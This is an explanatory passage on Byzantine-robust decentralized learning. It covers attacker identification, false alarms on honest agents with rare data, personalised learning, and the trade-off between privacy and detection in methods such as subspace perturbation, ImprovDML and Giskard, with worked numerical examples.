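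The negative scores indicate how large the positive scores of honest agents are likely to be. Agent i finds the lowest threshold r at which the number of scores at or below −r is at most a chosen fraction of the number at or above r. It then excludes every neighbour that scores at least r. Suppose the fraction is 0.2 and ten neighbours score 40, 35, 30, 28, 3, 1, −1, −2, −2 and −4. For r just above 2, one score is below −r and five are above r, so the agent excludes the top five. If the attackers are the four with scores of 28 or more, the agent has wrongly excluded the honest neighbour that scored 3.

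After the exclusions, links may work in only one direction, so W is no longer doubly stochastic. To give every remaining agent equal weight, each one estimates its influence weight π_i and divides its gradient by that estimate. The mean squared gradient then falls to zero at the same rate as without attackers, in proportion to 1/√(hK) for h honest agents and K rounds.

The guarantee requires that all honest agents draw their data from the same distribution, that Byzantine agents make up less than half the network, and that their data differ noticeably from honest data. With enough data, honest agents then find all their Byzantine neighbours with high probability, and the share of honest agents among those they exclude stays close to the chosen fraction. For an agent with few Byzantine neighbours, the proof instead limits the number of honest exclusions to 2(log n)³. With the 150 agents in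 the experiments, this limit is about 252, which is more than the number of agents and so guarantees nothing.

In those experiments, each pair of agents had a 50% chance of being linked, and 20% of agents were Byzantine. The table shows percentage accuracy on handwritten digits for two of the three robust rules. BALANCE discards models that differ too much from the agent's own.

| Attack | Robust rule | Rule alone | With identification | Honest share of excluded neighbours |
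|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | IOS | 95.2 | 97.4 | 39.9 |
| Corrupted images | BALANCE | 86.5 | 97.1 | 5.4 |
| Random gradients | IOS | 76.3 | 96.9 | 18.7 |
| Random gradients | BALANCE | 97.3 | 97.3 | 16.6 |
| Reversed gradients | IOS | 10.9 | 97.4 | 11.3 |
| Reversed gradients | BALANCE | 97.2 | 97.3 | 16.8 |

The agents found every attacker in all six cases. The honest share was below 20% according to the paper's text, but it exceeded 20% in five of the 18 cases across digits and clothing images. The improvement over a filter depends on which filter is used. IOS did poorly because of a wrong setting for the number of Byzantine neighbours, according to the paper. BALANCE was already almost as good under two of the three attacks.

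A single missed attacker can greatly reduce accuracy, because the agents use a plain weighted average after the exclusions. In one test with reversed gradients and only 10% Byzantine agents, 99.9% of honest agents found all their Byzantine neighbours, yet average accuracy fell to 78.8%. With 135 honest agents and five runs, 99.9% corresponds to one agent missing an attacker in one run, and one failed run out of five would also explain the drop in accuracy.

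An attacker who knows the test can evade it. It can send ĝ + v and ĝ − v as its two gradients, which gives it a score of −‖v‖², or it can behave honestly until the test ends. The theory excludes the first attack by assuming that attackers compute both gradients honestly from corrupt data. The paper does not cover attackers that change their behaviour over time, which it leaves to future work.

### Why honest agents set off alarms

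Suppose most agents in a network have data with mean 3, one honest agent has data with mean 6, and every agent's model is at 3. If the noise in each half-sample gradient has a standard deviation of 0.1, the ordinary agents get scores of around 0.01, positive or negative. The honest agent with mean 6 has a gradient of about −3 on both halves, so it scores about 9. An attacker that changes its mean from 3 to 6 gets the same score. More data make the false alarm more certain, because they reduce the noise but not the difference between the means.

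A hospital that is the only one to see a rare disease is in the same position. Robust aggregators also discard such data, but a detector may cut the hospital off. Testing a neighbour's model on local data doesn't solve this either. UBAR drops the models most distant from the agent's own and keeps those with the lowest loss on the agent's data. Bakshi and colleagues found that UBAR did worse when honest agents' data differed, which they attribute to its inability to tell whether a high loss comes from an attack or from unusual data.

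Breaking the tie requires outside knowledge, such as an audit of the hospital's records. Estimates of each batch's influence can show which data to audit, but not whether the data are genuine.

### Personalised learning as containment

In personalised learning, agents keep different models and give more weight to neighbours whose models or data resemble theirs. One common form minimises

Σ_i f_i(x_i) + ½ Σ_(i,j) a_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖²,

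where the second sum runs over the links and a_ij sets how strongly a link pulls two models together. For the quadratic losses on the path, the consensus update with a constant step size already does this, with a_ij = w_ij/η. At η = 0.1, both links have a strength of 3.33.

If agent 2 finds agent 1 too different and reduces the strength of their link to 0.1, the models settle as follows:

| | Both links at 3.33 | Link between 1 and 2 at 0.1 |
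|---|---|---|
| All honest: agents 1, 2 and 3 | 2.31, 3.00, 3.69 | 0.37, 4.09, 4.53 |
| Agent 1 repeats 9: agents 2 and 3 | 7.37, 7.06 | 4.56, 4.89 |

Without agent 1, the other two would settle at 4.30 and 4.70, so the weak link removes most of the damage. But if agent 1 is honest, it and the others learn almost nothing from each other, as the first row shows. This may be acceptable for an agent with plenty of data, but not for one with as few cases as the Zurich hospital.

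Similarity is also easy to fake. An attacker that copies its victim's model and changes it slightly in each round gets a large weight, and the changes can add up to a backdoor.

### Privacy and detection

Agents' messages can reveal their data even when the data themselves are never sent. In softmax regression, for each class, the gradient on a single image is a multiple of that image, so a neighbour that receives the gradient can recover the image except for its brightness. In VALID, every agent sends its final gradient to the whole network. On the path, a gradient of 3 when the model is 3 reveals that the agent's mean is 0.

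A detector depends on this leakage. Any test that distinguishes a mean of 6 from a mean of 3 measures the agent's data, whether or not the agent is honest. Adding noise to the messages makes it harder both to detect a compromised agent and to infer an honest agent's data. If noise raises the standard deviation of messages from 1 to 10, finding a shift of 0.5 with the same confidence takes 10,000 messages instead of 100. Anyone who averages that many messages also gets an equally precise estimate of an honest agent's data.

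Palanciyan, Li and Heusdens (2025), in *On the Privacy-Robustness Trade-off in Distributed Average Consensus*, studied this conflict for agents that want the exact average of their private numbers. They use consensus ADMM and a related method, PDMM, in a form where each agent keeps an auxiliary variable for every link. Subspace perturbation starts these variables at large random values. Part of this noise fades, and the rest circulates around loops in the graph. In a triangle, for example, each agent can have an extra 1,000 on its link to the next agent and −1,000 on its link to the previous one. The two cancel in the agent's own model but remain in its messages. The average therefore stays exact while the messages hide the data. (On the three-agent path, which has no loop, all the noise would fade.)

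To find attackers, each agent takes the median of the absolute values it receives and measures each value's distance from that median. A value is suspicious if its distance exceeds a set multiple of the median distance, and the agent temporarily ignores a neighbour whose values are suspicious in most rounds of a short window. The test assumes that fewer than half of any agent's neighbours are corrupt. If the values are 1, 3, 4 and 100, the median is 3.5 and the median distance is 1.5. With the multiple of 13 used for ADMM, the limit is 19.5, so 100 is suspicious because its distance is 96.5. If privacy noise raises the median distance to 100, the limit becomes 1,300 and the test misses the same false value.

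In simulations with 50 agents, the honest agents' numbers were around 25 and one corrupt agent used 10,000, enough to move the average to about 225. With a noise variance of 10,000, the agents using ADMM eventually found the attacker, but those using PDMM did not do so reliably. More noise led to more missed detections, while false alarms stayed rare. Palanciyan and colleagues conclude that perfect secrecy makes every detector useless. This is true when the corrupt agent misreports its own number but follows the protocol, but too broad when it breaks the protocol, because cryptographic checks can expose some violations without revealing any data.

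*ImprovDML* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does not use detection. Each agent adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every entry of its gradient, takes a step and sends the result. It then combines its model with a point that is certain to lie in the convex hull of its regular neighbours' models. This requires that fewer than one in p + 1 of the agents it hears from be Byzantine, where p is the number of parameters. The number of neighbours and amount of computation needed limit the method to small models, as with other rules that stay inside the hull.

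The privacy guarantee, concentrated geo-privacy, weakens as two datasets become more different, so it hides small changes in a record well and large ones less well. If the gradient changes by at most L′ times the change in the data, one noisy gradient has a privacy loss proportional to L′²/(2σ²) times the squared distance between the datasets. Standard differential privacy instead protects equally against any change to one record, which usually requires limiting the length of gradients.

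Adding noise for privacy reduces accuracy. The error bound of Liu and colleagues contains a term proportional to pσ² that longer training does not reduce. The bound is probably too pessimistic when mixing is doubly stochastic, because the added noise then acts like ordinary gradient noise, whose effect shrinks with the step size. Noise also spreads out the honest models, which enlarges their convex hull and gives attackers more room inside it.

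Cryptography can limit what attackers do without exposing the agents' data. In *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026), the agents jointly compute an approximate median of each parameter by binary search. In every step, each agent answers whether its value is at most a public number p_t. It splits the answer into secret shares, random-looking pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined, and sends them to a small committee. The committee verifies that the answer is 0 or 1 without learning which, and a tree of committees adds up the answers. The top committee adds noise to the total and publishes only the result.

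For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, a search from −128 to 128 without noise finds after eight steps that the median lies between 2 and 3, inclusive. The value 100 has no more effect than any other value above 3, because a lie changes each count by at most one. Giskard requires that fewer than a quarter of all agents are Byzantine and that the attacker picks them before the agents form committees. Agents must also be able to send messages to their committees, so the method is unsuitable for networks where they can reach only a few fixed neighbours.

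The traffic per agent grows with a power of log n, not with n. In experiments with up to a million participants, Giskard reduced the worst-case traffic per agent by almost a factor of 1,000 compared with its closest competitor, with comparable robustness. But keeping data private makes the counts much less accurate on small networks. The agents need 11 counts per parameter to find values between −1 and 1 to within 0.001, so 100 rounds of training a softmax classifier for MNIST, with 7,850 parameters, require about 8.6 million counts. At a privacy budget of 1, a fairly loose setting, the formula of Touat and colleagues gives the noise in each count a standard deviation of about 2,100. This noise hardly matters among a million agents, but among 1,000 it is too large for the count to be useful.

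| Method | What it hides | Compromised agents tolerated | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace perturbation with median test | Local data, behind noise on the links | Fewer than half of each agent's neighbours, if the noise is small | More missed attackers as the noise grows |
| ImprovDML | Gradients, behind Gaussian noise | Fewer than 1 in p + 1 of each agent's neighbours | Lower accuracy and heavy computation |
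| Giskard | Each agent's model; only noisy counts are public | Fewer than a quarter of all agents | Many counts per parameter, and too much noise in small networks |

Neither ImprovDML nor Giskard identifies an attacker, so a compromised agent can keep attacking throughout training. Giskard's use of the median also means that an honest agent with rare data is outvoted, and because the votes are secret, the other agents cannot find out whose data is being lost.
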